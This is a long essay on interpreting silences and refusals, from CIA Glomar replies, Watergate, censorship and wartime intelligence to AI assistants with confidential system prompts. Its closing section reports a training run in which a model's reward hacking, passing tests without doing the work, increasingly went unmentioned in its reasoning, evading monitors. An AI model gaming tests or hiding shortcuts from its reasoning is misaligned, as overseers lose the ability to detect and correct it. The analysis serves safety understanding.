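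A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, made a similar argument when it heard Phillippi's case a second time, in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1981). The judges noted that the public had accepted first the mining story and then the submarine story, and that the second might also be a cover story. If the CIA handled true stories differently from false ones, foreign intelligence services could tell which were which. The judges wrote that even if the agency had nothing left to hide, "that itself may be worth hiding".

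Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) calls agencies' use of the "neither confirm nor deny" reply "rampant". People who want records have good reason to object, but an agency that gave this reply only when it had a real secret would expose the secret. Officials also have to avoid denying false rumours, even embarrassing ones, because each denial makes the next refusal more revealing. A reporter can check for this by finding old questions whose answers are now known to be innocent and seeing whether the agency refused to answer those too. Similarly, a former employee who denies nine rumours and says "I can't discuss that" about the tenth has probably confirmed the tenth.

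Courts don't have to accept the reply on the agency's word. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the first appeal, the D.C. Circuit required the CIA to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could neither confirm nor deny, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation before a judge relied on secret evidence. Information can also still come out elsewhere. The government had already retreated from part of its position because of what it disclosed in a tax case in Los Angeles.

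In May 1977, a new administration abandoned the reply and acknowledged 154 documents of the kind Phillippi wanted. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4. Anyone who had treated the reply as a confession would have been right about the Glomar, but the good evidence came from the newspapers rather than the CIA's wording.

### Bernstein counts to ten

In October 1972, Woodward and his colleague Carl Bernstein were tracing a secret fund that had paid for political espionage on behalf of Nixon's re-election campaign. They believed that H. R. Haldeman, the president's chief of staff, was one of five people who controlled it, and that Hugh Sloan, the campaign's former treasurer, had told a grand jury so.

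*All the President's Men* (Woodward and Bernstein, 1974) describes the evening of 24 October, when the reporters had three sources for a story but the managing editor said he would feel more comfortable with a fourth. It was after 7:30, and the story couldn't wait beyond 7:50. Bernstein rang a lawyer at the Justice Department, who said he would like to help but couldn't say anything.

So Bernstein suggested a signal. He would count to ten, and if there was any reason to hold the story back, the lawyer should hang up before he finished. If the lawyer was still on the line after ten, the story was all right. "Hang up, right?" the lawyer asked. Bernstein said that was right and counted to ten. The lawyer was still there, and Bernstein thanked him effusively. "You've got it straight now?" the lawyer asked. Bernstein thanked him again and told his editors that they had a fourth confirmation.

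Barry Sussman, the city editor, recalled telling him, "That's madness, Carl." The Post published the story anyway. The next morning, Sloan's lawyer correctly denied on television that Sloan had told the grand jury about Haldeman.

The Justice Department lawyer had been trying to warn Woodward and Bernstein. In their account, he had got the instructions backwards. Perry reports that a year later the lawyer told Sussman it was Bernstein who had "got his own signals mixed up". In both versions, Bernstein mistook the lawyer's warning for a yes.

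Bernstein and the lawyer had never properly agreed on the instructions. The lawyer asked about them twice, which should have worried Bernstein, but each time Bernstein reassured him instead of having him repeat them in his own words.

They didn't test the signal either. Bernstein could have started with a statement they both knew was false, such as that Haldeman worked for the Post, and counted to ten. If the lawyer had stayed on the line, Bernstein would have discovered the mix-up in less than a minute.

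Letting inaction mean "yes" was also a poor choice, because a person who is confused, distracted or ignorant of the answer will stay on the line too. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the lawyer didn't know the answer and would just wait, and a 20% chance, if he did know it, that he had the rule backwards. He would then stay on the line 90% of the time if the story was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That is far too weak to settle whether to accuse the president's chief of staff.

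Bernstein thought of the lawyer as a fourth source, but the first three barely supported the claim about the grand jury. The reporters later admitted that they had never asked Sloan exactly what the grand jury had asked him or what he had replied. Bernstein had questioned their FBI source only superficially. That agent first called the chief of staff "John Haldeman" and then, according to Perry, explained that he could never remember first names. Woodward had relied on another code with Deep Throat, their secret source in the government, instead of getting a clear statement. They needed a second person who knew about Sloan's testimony and would describe it in words.

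### Reading the denials of the Haldeman story

The story made two claims, that Haldeman controlled the fund and that Sloan had said so under oath. Bernstein couldn't have learned which of them was wrong from a signal with only two settings, even if it had worked.

The White House's denial had the same ambiguity. Before publication, a deputy press secretary told Woodward that his inquiry was "based on misinformation because the reference to Bob Haldeman is untrue". Woodward asked what that meant and got no explanation. He and Bernstein had spent months reading official evasions, and this sounded like another. They judged the denial halfhearted and included it in the story. But the reference could also have been untrue because the testimony had never happened, which they don't seem to have considered.

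After the story fell apart, Woodward asked his question again in a form that left no room for a narrow denial. Sloan's lawyer, Stoner, was "absolutely certain" that Sloan hadn't named Haldeman to the grand jury, and said that Sloan hadn't told the FBI or any other federal investigator either. Woodward then asked whether Haldeman controlled the fund, regardless of whom Sloan had told. "No comment," said Stoner. He also said this when asked whether the Post owed Haldeman an apology, but finally said that he wouldn't recommend one. Sloan himself told Bernstein that the denial was "strictly limited to your story".

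Stoner had rejected one claim outright and refused to discuss the claim next to it. His refusal was informative because a lawyer so ready to deny the first claim would probably have liked to deny the second. It wasn't proof, since he might have declined to discuss the fund whatever the truth was. Later evidence showed that Haldeman had been deeply involved. In Michigan Public's *40 Years On, Woodward And Bernstein Recall Reporting On Watergate* (2014), Bernstein says that he and Woodward had the substance right but the attribution wrong.

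The misreading still harmed the two reporters and a source. The White House called the story "shabby journalism", the reporters discussed resigning, and Deep Throat told Woodward that they had set the investigation back by months. Time's *Woodstein Meets Deep Throat* recounts that, in their confusion, they also exposed their FBI source to his superior.

### Making the restriction visible

A publisher who can't print something may still be able to show readers that something is missing. Several newspapers left their editorial columns blank during India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government censored the press. The blank column in the *Ranchi Express* carried the censor's signature, according to Outlook India's *Indira Gandhi’s Emergency Excesses*, so readers could see who was responsible. Outlook India's *The Blank Editorials Of Emergency* reports that *Himmat Weekly* ran blank editorials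 in its first two issues under the Emergency, then learned that blank space also broke the rules.

South African newspapers had the same experience after the government imposed emergency rule in June 1986. *The Sowetan* left gaps where censorship had removed its reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Blank Spaces in Censored S. African Papers 'Subversive'* quotes the paper's front-page announcement that the police considered the gaps subversive and that it would now fill them with "the most innocuous of writings". The announcement gave readers reason to wonder about every dull paragraph that followed. The *Weekly Mail* printed black strips over the words that its lawyers thought illegal. South African History Online records that the authorities eventually banned such signs of censorship as well. Such a ban stops a country's press from showing that it is censored, much as a self-concealing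 clause stops an employee from revealing that the clause exists.

These devices reveal different amounts. A blank column gives away that a piece is missing and roughly how long it was, but not its subject. Black strips leave the surrounding sentences in place, so a reader can often guess the subject and sometimes the words. However, the *Weekly Mail*'s strips marked what its lawyers feared to print, which may have been more than a censor would have cut. Other South African papers ran a standing panel on the front page. Papers Past's *‘Comfortable coma of submission’* describes panels warning readers that the regulations prevented papers from giving "all the essential news". A reader learned from the panel that there were gaps, but not whether any particular story had one. (Warrant canaries turn the method round by removing a notice instead of printing one.)

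The Guardian published a much more useful notice in October 2009, which CJR's *Guardian Gag Lifted* (2009) reprints. The newspaper reported that the House of Commons' published order papers contained a question for a minister, but that it couldn't identify the question, the minister or the MP who had asked it. It couldn't explain why either, because "legal obstacles, which cannot be identified, involve proceedings, which cannot be mentioned". It could add only that the case involved Carter-Ruck, a London law firm that specialises in suing the media.

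A determined reader could identify the question from that, because the order papers were public and one of the questions in them named Carter-Ruck. Paul Farrelly, a Labour MP, had asked about an injunction that the firm and its client, the oil trader Trafigura, had obtained on 11 September. It stopped publication of the Minton report, which concerned the alleged dumping of toxic waste in Ivory Coast. Carter-Ruck gave way the next day, before the Guardian's editor could challenge the ban in court.

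The notice was accurate, but many readers wrongly concluded from it that somebody had gone to court to stop a newspaper from reporting on Parliament. Press Gazette carried Carter-Ruck's reply that the firm had obtained the order weeks before Farrelly tabled his question and had never meant it to cover Parliament. The firm conceded that the order, as worded, prevented the Guardian from reporting the question. It also pointed out that the paper had consented since 18 September to leaving the order in place until the parties resolved the dispute. The Guardian could hardly have explained any of this in its notice without breaking the order.

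Readers also couldn't judge from the notice whether the Minton report was right, since a court can restrain a true document as easily as a false one. Even Farrelly couldn't be sure what the notice referred to. According to UK Parliament's *Point of Order* (2009), he told the Commons that he had telephoned the Guardian that morning to ask whether he was the MP in question.

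## How intelligence analysts test explanations for silence

Intelligence analysts usually can't go back to a source and ask again, as a reporter can after an evasive answer, because the source is a foreign government, a radio station or an agent behind enemy lines. They have to work out what a silence means from whatever else they can observe.

Richards Heuer of the CIA wrote a well-known procedure for choosing between explanations, called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It appears as a chapter in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects work he wrote between 1978 and 1986. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, Niemoczynski (2025) says Heuer's work is still widely influential.

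Heuer thought most analysts pick the explanation they already suspect, check that the evidence supports it, and stop. But the same evidence often supports other explanations too. For example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer calls evidence *diagnostic* if it changes the relative likelihood of the explanations, and the likelihood ratio measures that change.

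His procedure has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and lists the evidence for and against each. She puts both into a grid and judges how well each piece of evidence, taken one at a time, fits every explanation. Next she removes evidence that fits all of them equally well, and tries to disprove explanations rather than confirm them. She then checks which few items the conclusion depends on, reports the likelihood of every explanation, and says what future events would change her mind.

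Heuer tells analysts to record missing evidence as well as the evidence they have, because people naturally attend to what they can see. He says expected evidence may be missing because the event didn't happen, because it isn't normally visible, because somebody is hiding it, or because nobody looked.

### Six explanations for one farewell post

At least six explanations could account for why the researcher left safety out of her farewell post. She may have had nothing to tell, known too little, been afraid, followed a policy of never discussing safety in public, been distracted by a new job, or meant to deceive her readers.

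An analyst lists these six explanations because each would account for the silence, so the silence alone is little help in choosing between them. She has to ask what else each one predicts. Suppose she learns that the researcher used to post about safety every month but said nothing for a year after the company fully released her from her contract.

| Explanation | What else it predicts | Monthly posts before she left | Silent for a year after release |
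|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to tell | Colleagues who are free to speak have no complaints | Fits | Fits |
| Ignorance | Her job kept her away from the important tests | Unlikely | Fits |
| Fear | She says more once the penalty has gone | Fits | Unlikely |
| Standing policy | She has never discussed safety in public | Unlikely | Fits |
| Distraction | She posts less about everything, for a while | Fits | Unlikely |
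| Deception | Documents contradict what she says when asked | Fits | Fits |

The analyst spends an hour reading the old posts, which make two explanations unlikely. The evidence from the year after the release is more useful because it makes fear less likely, and fear is the explanation outsiders most want to test. It doesn't rule out fear, since the woman who stayed silent may still worry about her friends at the company or her next job.

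Heuer suggests ranking explanations by how many pieces of evidence count against each, and treating the one with the fewest as probably the most likely. In this table "nothing to tell" and "deception" tie, with none. The tie shows a weakness in counting, because a suspicious person can make deception fit almost anything. Heuer calls the ranking rough, and says that an analyst can put a probability in each cell instead. This helps because an explanation that allows for every outcome can't make all of them highly likely. If a researcher with nothing to tell would leave safety out of her post 90% of the time, while a deceiver would do so half the time and write false praise the other half, the omission favours "nothing to tell" by 1.8 to 1.

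The best way to separate the two explanations is to ask a precise question whose answer somebody can check. If an employee says that her team finished a particular test in March, and the company's records later show that it didn't, deception becomes much more likely.

Heuer warns analysts not to reject the possibility of deception merely because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. He says they should keep the possibility open until they have searched systematically for evidence and found none. This advice is sensible as long as finding nothing can count against deception, but it is easy to misuse.

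Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, made a terrible argument that didn't meet that condition. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who wrote that Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Sabotage would surely have alarmed him too. If both sabotage and its absence confirm a plot, neither is evidence of one. The government went on to intern Japanese-Americans, and the American service that monitored enemy broadcasts later had to recruit Japanese linguists from the camps.

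### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything striking them. Two years later Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he came across recent foreign scientific journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had made the work secret. He wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

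The inference seems stronger than the other explanations. If fission had turned out to be a dead end, papers would probably have dwindled over a few years, and somebody would have published the disappointing results. If the war had simply distracted physicists, papers on most other subjects should have become scarce too. A long-standing policy of secrecy couldn't explain the gap, because the same journals had printed a great deal about fission in 1939, as Flyorov knew from working in the field.

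Distraction was hard to rule out. Western governments recruited nuclear physicists to work on radar, so fission papers could have become unusually scarce even if nobody was building a bomb. To tell the two explanations apart, Flyorov would have needed to know what the missing authors were doing.

Americans also had not responded to the Soviet discovery of 1940, which helped persuade the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that the Nazi-Soviet pact gave Americans a good reason not to reply. Politics could well explain why they ignored one Soviet paper, but not why they had stopped publishing their own.

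The silence began as a precaution. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to restrict what others could learn about chain reactions, because they foresaw how powerful a weapon might be. That attempt failed, but American journals began withholding papers in 1940. The US Army did not take over the bomb project until 1942, so a Soviet reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion in late 1940 would have been too hasty. The missing papers then showed mainly that physicists feared a German bomb. Flyorov was right in 1942 because the silence by then had a different cause.

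Flyorov's letter gets a little too much credit for the Soviet weapons programme. According to an archivist's summary of a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his scientists and by intelligence reports about the British and American work. A spy's report that a project exists is better evidence than the absence of papers from a journal. Flyorov's inference was still useful because it gave the government a reason to look for such reports and take them seriously.

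### George checks the wartime analysts

One correct guess doesn't show that a method works. Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, had a rare chance to check a large collection of old inferences against the enemy's own records.

During the Second World War, the US Federal Communications Commission monitored foreign radio. Its analysts tried to infer from Nazi propaganda what German leaders knew, expected and intended. In a 1959 book, Alexander L. George reconstructed the reasoning in their reports and compared their conclusions with captured German documents. The CIA's review, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, calls this a unique opportunity to validate such inferences. The book's 20 case studies cover questions such as whether Germany would launch an offensive against Russia in 1943 and whether it expected an Allied second front in 1942.

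The analysts assumed that propaganda has some connection to real policy. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis, explains George's reasoning. A government can mislead its listeners about many things, but if its broadcasts are unrelated to its plans, they will stop serving its purposes. An analyst who understands those purposes can therefore infer the plan from the broadcast.

British analysts did this well with Germany's V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets later fired at London. They assumed that the Nazis would not deliberately mislead the German public about an increase in German power, so when broadcasts promised retaliation in 1943, the analysts inferred that some new weapon existed. They also assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise retaliation more than three months before he could deliver it. On that assumption, analysts can estimate the date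 from a promise, and silence means that the weapon is probably not close to ready.

### Why a theme's disappearance matters more than its frequency

Unlike many of his contemporaries, George thought that qualitative judgements often gave stronger inferences than frequency counts. Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, quotes a 1959 judgement that counting frequencies had been the main activity in the field during the 1930s and 1940s. Researchers recorded how often a word or theme appeared, then compared the totals. George paid particular attention to what he called *dichotomous attributes*, features that a text either has or lacks.

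A table of totals can hide a silence. A station might praise its army forty times a week and mention peace talks once. The table would change much more if the praise fell to thirty than if the mention of peace talks disappeared, even though the station would then have dropped a subject altogether, probably because somebody told it to.

The monitoring service noticed a missing theme of this kind just before Pearl Harbor. In its report of 6 December 1941, which Mercado quotes in *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, the service wrote that "Radio Tokyo makes no peace appeals", in contrast to earlier periods of tension in the Pacific. The missing appeals were meaningful mainly because the analysts knew how the station usually behaved in a crisis. They could see that this time was different, but they didn't know when or where Japan would attack.

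The CIA's reviewer thought that George overstated his case against counting, and that the real question was how best to combine the two approaches. That seems right, because an analyst who says that a theme has vanished needs a reliable record of how often it used to appear, and producing that record requires counting.

### What George's accuracy score can show

George scored the inferences and found that many were correct. But he could score only the ones that German records confirmed or contradicted, so the percentage correct among those may differ from the percentage correct overall. Suppose analysts made 100 inferences, the records settled 60, and 48 of those were right. Their score would be 80%, but their accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on the other 40.

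Easy predictions can also inflate a score. An analyst who predicts every week for a year that the enemy won't attack will be right 50 times out of 52 if the enemy attacks in two of those weeks, but will have missed both attacks. George's score covered inferences from what the broadcasts contained as well as from what they left out, so it doesn't measure how well people interpret silence.

His case studies include misses. The American analysts did worse than the British on the V-weapons. It is also hard for analysts to notice that a subject is missing if they have no reason to expect it. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, nobody had briefed the Americans to look for signs that Germany was worried about that region, and they kept searching for German views on a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

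George also recognised that leaders may choose not to prepare their public for an operation in order to keep it a surprise, in which case their broadcasts will sound normal whether or not an attack is coming. Terrazas describes the same difficulty before an Allied landing in Italy, when American monitors listened for signs that the Germans expected it and heard none. Resistance was light, which suggests that the Germans were unaware of the plan. But the monitors couldn't have concluded this from the silence beforehand, because a German commander who had discovered the plan and was preparing an ambush would also have kept it off the radio.

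George cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis could become an objective tool for certain kinds of inference, and that analysts could improve its techniques. Terrazas adds that even good inferences were hard to use, because policymakers who asked for the evidence often found it thin.

### The missing mistakes in messages from the Netherlands

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent British-trained agents into occupied Europe to organise sabotage. Its radio operators tapped out coded messages to London. The Germans were always trying to capture these operators, because if they could make one keep transmitting, they could ask London for weapons, money and more agents.

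SOE therefore gave its operators *security checks*, deliberate mistakes that they had to include in every message. A German with the radio and the code could imitate almost everything else. A captured operator could warn London by leaving the mistakes out, and his captors would not notice unless they knew about the checks. Leaving them out was a form of silence whose meaning both sides had agreed on in advance, unlike Bernstein's count to ten.

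The Germans caught Huub Lauwers, a Dutch operator, in The Hague in March 1942. His check was to make a mistake at every sixteenth letter. In some of the messages he had ready to send, that letter fell in the word "stop", so he told his captors that his check was to misspell "stop". They believed him, and he then agreed to transmit for them, expecting London to see at once that the real check was missing.

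Staff in London carried on as though nothing had happened, and before the end of the month they had dropped another agent to a reception party that the Germans controlled. They had an excuse for ignoring the omission. Genuine operators, working in fear and in a hurry, sometimes forgot their checks. Bad reception could also garble a message and hide a deliberate mistake among accidental ones. The staff badly wanted a working network in the Netherlands, and every message seemed to show that they had one.

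The excuse was reasonable, but it did not rule out capture. To use invented figures, suppose London thought there was a 10% chance that the Germans had caught an operator, that a free operator forgot his check in 20% of messages, and that a captured one left it out of 90%. One missing check would then raise the chance of capture to 33%. If this operator had a good record and forgot only 5% of the time, it would rise to 67%. Even the lower result is far too high to justify parachuting in another person to meet the operator.

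London also had to test the suspicion carefully. Asking Lauwers a personal question, such as the name of his school, would have shown only that he was there, which he was, with Germans beside him. A better test was to drop an agent at a place that no message from the Netherlands had mentioned and have him look at the network from outside.

Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, later described another absence, a lack of coding errors. Agents working under pressure often made mistakes that left London unable to read their messages. The Dutch agents almost never did. Marks suspected that they were working calmly, with plenty of time and perhaps some help, as a prisoner might. A forgetful free agent should make more coding errors than most, so the lack of errors was evidence against London's excuse. Marks told the story decades later, knowing how it had ended, and may have remembered his suspicions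 as clearer than they were.

The Germans kept the deception going for about two years. They captured some fifty agents and murdered most of them, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. Two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison in August 1943 and eventually reached Britain with news of the deception. The Germans had already used the captured radios to tell London that the two men were working for Germany, and the British locked them up.

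### The Iraqi scientists who would not speak alone

The United Nations Security Council gave the weapons inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but the scientists mostly refused. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council on 27 January 2003 that all 11 people his team had asked had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at a government office. He suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked.

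American officials thought that Iraq was hiding weapons. On 5 February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq was concealing its programmes. As part of his case, he said that Saddam Hussein's government had warned scientists of serious consequences for themselves and their families if they revealed sensitive information, and had forced them to sign papers acknowledging that the punishment was death.

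If the threat was real, it explained the refusals whether or not there were weapons. A chemist who knew of a hidden stockpile would avoid a private interview because a leak might be traced to him. A chemist who knew the stockpile was gone would avoid one too, because the regime couldn't know what he had said, and having no secrets wouldn't prove his loyalty.

Suppose that 85% of scientists would refuse private interviews if Iraq had hidden weapons, and 80% would refuse if it didn't. An observer who thought there was an 80% chance of hidden weapons should raise that estimate to 81% after a refusal. Further refusals would add almost nothing, because all the scientists were afraid of the same government. Blix reported that 10 of the 38 people his inspectors had asked had accepted private interviews by 7 March, but he warned that it was difficult to rule out pressure on anyone interviewed inside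 Iraq.

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

A threat can be evidence in its own right, as the drugged curry was in *Silver Blaze*. Threatening scientists would strongly suggest that they had something to reveal if the government seldom threatened anyone. Saddam Hussein's government threatened people routinely and had other secrets to protect, including how weak it was, so its threats were weaker evidence that it had weapons of mass destruction. The Survey Group found that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons.

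Interviewing Iraqis beyond the regime's reach might have shown whether they were silent out of fear or because they were hiding something, and the CIA tried something similar. Sawsan Alhaddad, a doctor in Ohio, has said that the agency sent her to Baghdad in 2002 to question her brother, an engineer who had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme. He told her that the programme had been dead since 1991. According to her family, the CIA decided that he was lying. He might have been, but by then the agency was treating refusals to talk as evidence of hidden weapons, and it did not count even a denial to his own sister as evidence against them. Warren had reasoned in much the same way about the absence of sabotage.

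### What the observer knew beforehand

The four cases differ most in whether the observer knew how the source normally behaved and whether the silence was more likely under one explanation than under the others.

| Case | Did the observer know what was normal? | Did the silence separate the explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Flyorov and the journals | Yes, from working in the field before the war | Fairly well, though war work on radar could look similar |
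| The wartime radio monitors | Yes, from earlier broadcasts | Sometimes, but not when surprise mattered more than propaganda |
| London and the Dutch agents | Yes, from the agreed checks and other agents' errors | Yes, and London explained it away |
| The Iraqi scientists | Hardly, since none had ever been free to speak | No, because fear and concealment both predicted refusal |

London and Washington both went wrong, but they needed different remedies. London had good evidence and should have acted on it, even if that meant occasionally abandoning an agent who was still free. The refusals in Iraq were almost worthless as evidence, so studying them more closely would not have helped. Washington needed other kinds of evidence, such as documents, samples or interviews abroad.

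By the same test, the public silence of AI company staff usually looks more like the Iraqi case than the Dutch one, although the penalties are far milder than in Iraq.

### The inferences that nobody remembers

Flyorov is famous for inferring a secret bomb project from a gap in the journals because he turned out to be right. Many other scientists must have noticed a subject disappear from the journals, and most of the time the reason was probably a lost grant, a retired professor or a change of fashion. If 200 of them suspected a secret weapon and 4 were right, histories would mention only the 4, and this method would look much more reliable than it is.

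Terrazas describes some impressive later successes of American propaganda analysis. In November 1950, analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, while other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". He also cites internal reviews which found that the method would have predicted the Soviet bloc's break with Yugoslavia, perhaps weeks in advance. This is weaker evidence, because someone who already knows about the break can easily pick out the broadcasts that pointed to it and overlook the ones that didn't. One CIA office that used the analysts' work called their broader conclusions "dangerous".

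George's study has less of this problem because he scored inferences that the analysts had written down during the war, including the wrong ones. Anyone who regularly interprets silences could test their inferences the same way, by recording each one with a probability before the answer is known and keeping the dull cases where a silence turned out to mean nothing.

The monitoring service put its warning about Radio Tokyo in writing a day before the attack. A reader judging the value of that warning would also want to know how often the service had noticed an equally ominous gap and nothing had followed. No such record existed, because the report of 6 December 1941 was the first analysis the service ever published.

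## Reading refusals by AI models with confidential instructions

An AI model's silence can be easier to interpret than a person's, provided the observer knows what else could have caused it. The observer can often ask the model the same questions with and without the instructions that may be restricting it, and count the refusals each time. The analysts who listened to Radio Tokyo in 1941 couldn't run a similar test, which would have meant replaying the same week under a different government.

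Suppose a phone company puts an AI assistant on its website. A customer asks whether a rival's contract is cheaper, and the assistant says it can't help with that. The customer suspects that the company has told the assistant to hide an unfavourable comparison.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

Each time the customer sends a message, the company's software assembles one text for the model. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the conversation so far and the new message, with labels marking who supplied each part. The software shows the customer only the model's reply.

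The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. It distinguishes system messages, which OpenAI adds, from developer messages, which come from the business that built the application. Both are system prompts in the sense used here. If the two conflict, OpenAI's message takes priority, and the business's message takes priority over the customer's. Customers typically don't see OpenAI's message or the business's. Even the business may not know that OpenAI has added a message, so a restriction that looks like the phone company's may have come from OpenAI.

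Businesses have ordinary reasons to keep a prompt private. A competitor could copy wording that took months to write, and customers who knew the exact rules could look for gaps in them. The prompt might also mention an unannounced product. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* explains that companies often use prompts to steer models away from replies that would reflect badly on them. Because such reasons for confidentiality are common, a confidential prompt is very weak evidence that the company has something to hide.

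### Other causes of a refusal

The phone company may have given no instruction about rivals. The model's developer may have trained it to avoid price comparisons, perhaps because earlier versions often got them wrong. In that case the model would refuse the same question on any website.

A refusal may also come from a filter, a separate program that reads the question or the reply and substitutes a stock sentence if it finds something forbidden. The model may have written a full and honest answer that the customer never saw. A reply that appears and then vanishes suggests a filter. So does identical wording every time, though a model can also learn to repeat a stock phrase.

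The model may also refuse because it guesses that a refusal comes next in such a conversation, even though nobody at the company asked for one. It has learned how customer-service staff talk from a huge amount of text, and staff at a phone company seldom recommend a competitor.

Or the model may not have the information. It may have no access to the rival's current prices. It can also lose what the customer told it earlier. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model can still access.

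### What the developers' rules allow

A company that deploys a model can't make it say whatever the company wants, because the developer has trained it to follow the developer's rules first. The customer needs to know whether those rules let the model withhold a prompt, deny having one, or hide that it is refusing.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed a model to withhold confidential instructions, but told it to decline politely rather than lie about them. It also told the model to say explicitly when it couldn't carry out an instruction, subject to the rules on confidential information. So the phone company's assistant could refuse to show its prompt, but it shouldn't claim to have none.

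On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the old and new editions similar in philosophy and practice, and found the order of authority between OpenAI, businesses and users "fundamentally unchanged". The new edition therefore probably doesn't allow models to lie about their prompts, but anyone whose argument depends on the exact rule should check the edition that applied on the day of the conversation.

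Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. A business may limit Claude to certain tasks and have it decline to reveal certain information, including the system prompt. But Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. Denying that the system prompt exists would break the constitution's rule against lying.

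These rules give models more freedom than OpenAI's old exit agreements gave former employees. Someone under a self-concealing clause couldn't say that a contract restricted her, while a model that follows its developer's rules can say that it has instructions it won't share. In Grice's terms, the model can opt out, and the customer then knows not to treat the omission as an opinion.

But both documents describe intentions, and models don't always behave as their developers intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

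How much a customer should believe a denial depends on how reliably the model follows the honesty rule. Suppose the customer thinks there is an 80% chance that an assistant has a system prompt, and that an assistant without one would say it has none 90% of the time. If an assistant with a system prompt would falsely deny it only 5% of the time, a denial lowers the customer's estimate from 80% to about 18%. If the false denial rate is 50%, the estimate falls only to about 69%. A published honesty rule gives some reason to expect the lower rate, but only testing can show whether the model achieves it.

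### In what sense a model is "punished"

If the phone company's assistant recites its whole prompt, the company may complain to the developer or rewrite the prompt, but nothing happens to the model that produced the reply.

The penalty comes earlier, in training, when the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make low-scoring kinds of answer less common. People in the field call this "punishment", by analogy with animal training, and the analogy is reasonable for the effect on behaviour.

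An instruction in the phone company's prompt affects only that company's assistant, and only until somebody deletes it. A penalty in training affects the model wherever it is used, including at businesses that would be happy for it to speak. If a refusal stops when the prompt is removed, the prompt was probably the cause.

A model's reports about its own training are also unreliable. A former employee usually remembers signing a contract, even if she isn't allowed to mention it, but training changes a model's parameters and may leave no record that the model can consult. A model may therefore sincerely report that nothing restricts it while avoiding a subject every time. Asking "Are you free to discuss this?" works quite well with people but much less well with models.

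### Google's accidental penalty for candour

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad behaviour. The text is useful for this only if the bad behaviour appears in it. In October 2026, Google published evidence that training can easily make the text less useful for this purpose.

The problem was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the job, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else. Google had been penalising such shortcuts, and in one run it accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

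According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

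Suppose the 26% rise means that the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It would then have taken about 89 openly and 11 silently at the start, and 80 openly and 46 silently at the end. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, while the vocabulary fell by 61%, so the model would still have been admitting to most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words. Someone monitoring the run by searching for telltale words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had actually got worse.

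The model's silence also became less reassuring during training. Suppose an observer thinks a particular solution has a 20% chance of being a shortcut, and the model never mentions hacking when it has done the work properly. At the start of training, reasoning that didn't mention hacking would have lowered the observer's estimate to 2.7%. By the end, the same silence would have lowered it only to 8.3%, even if shortcuts had become no more common.

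In a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, rather than some other effect of training. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

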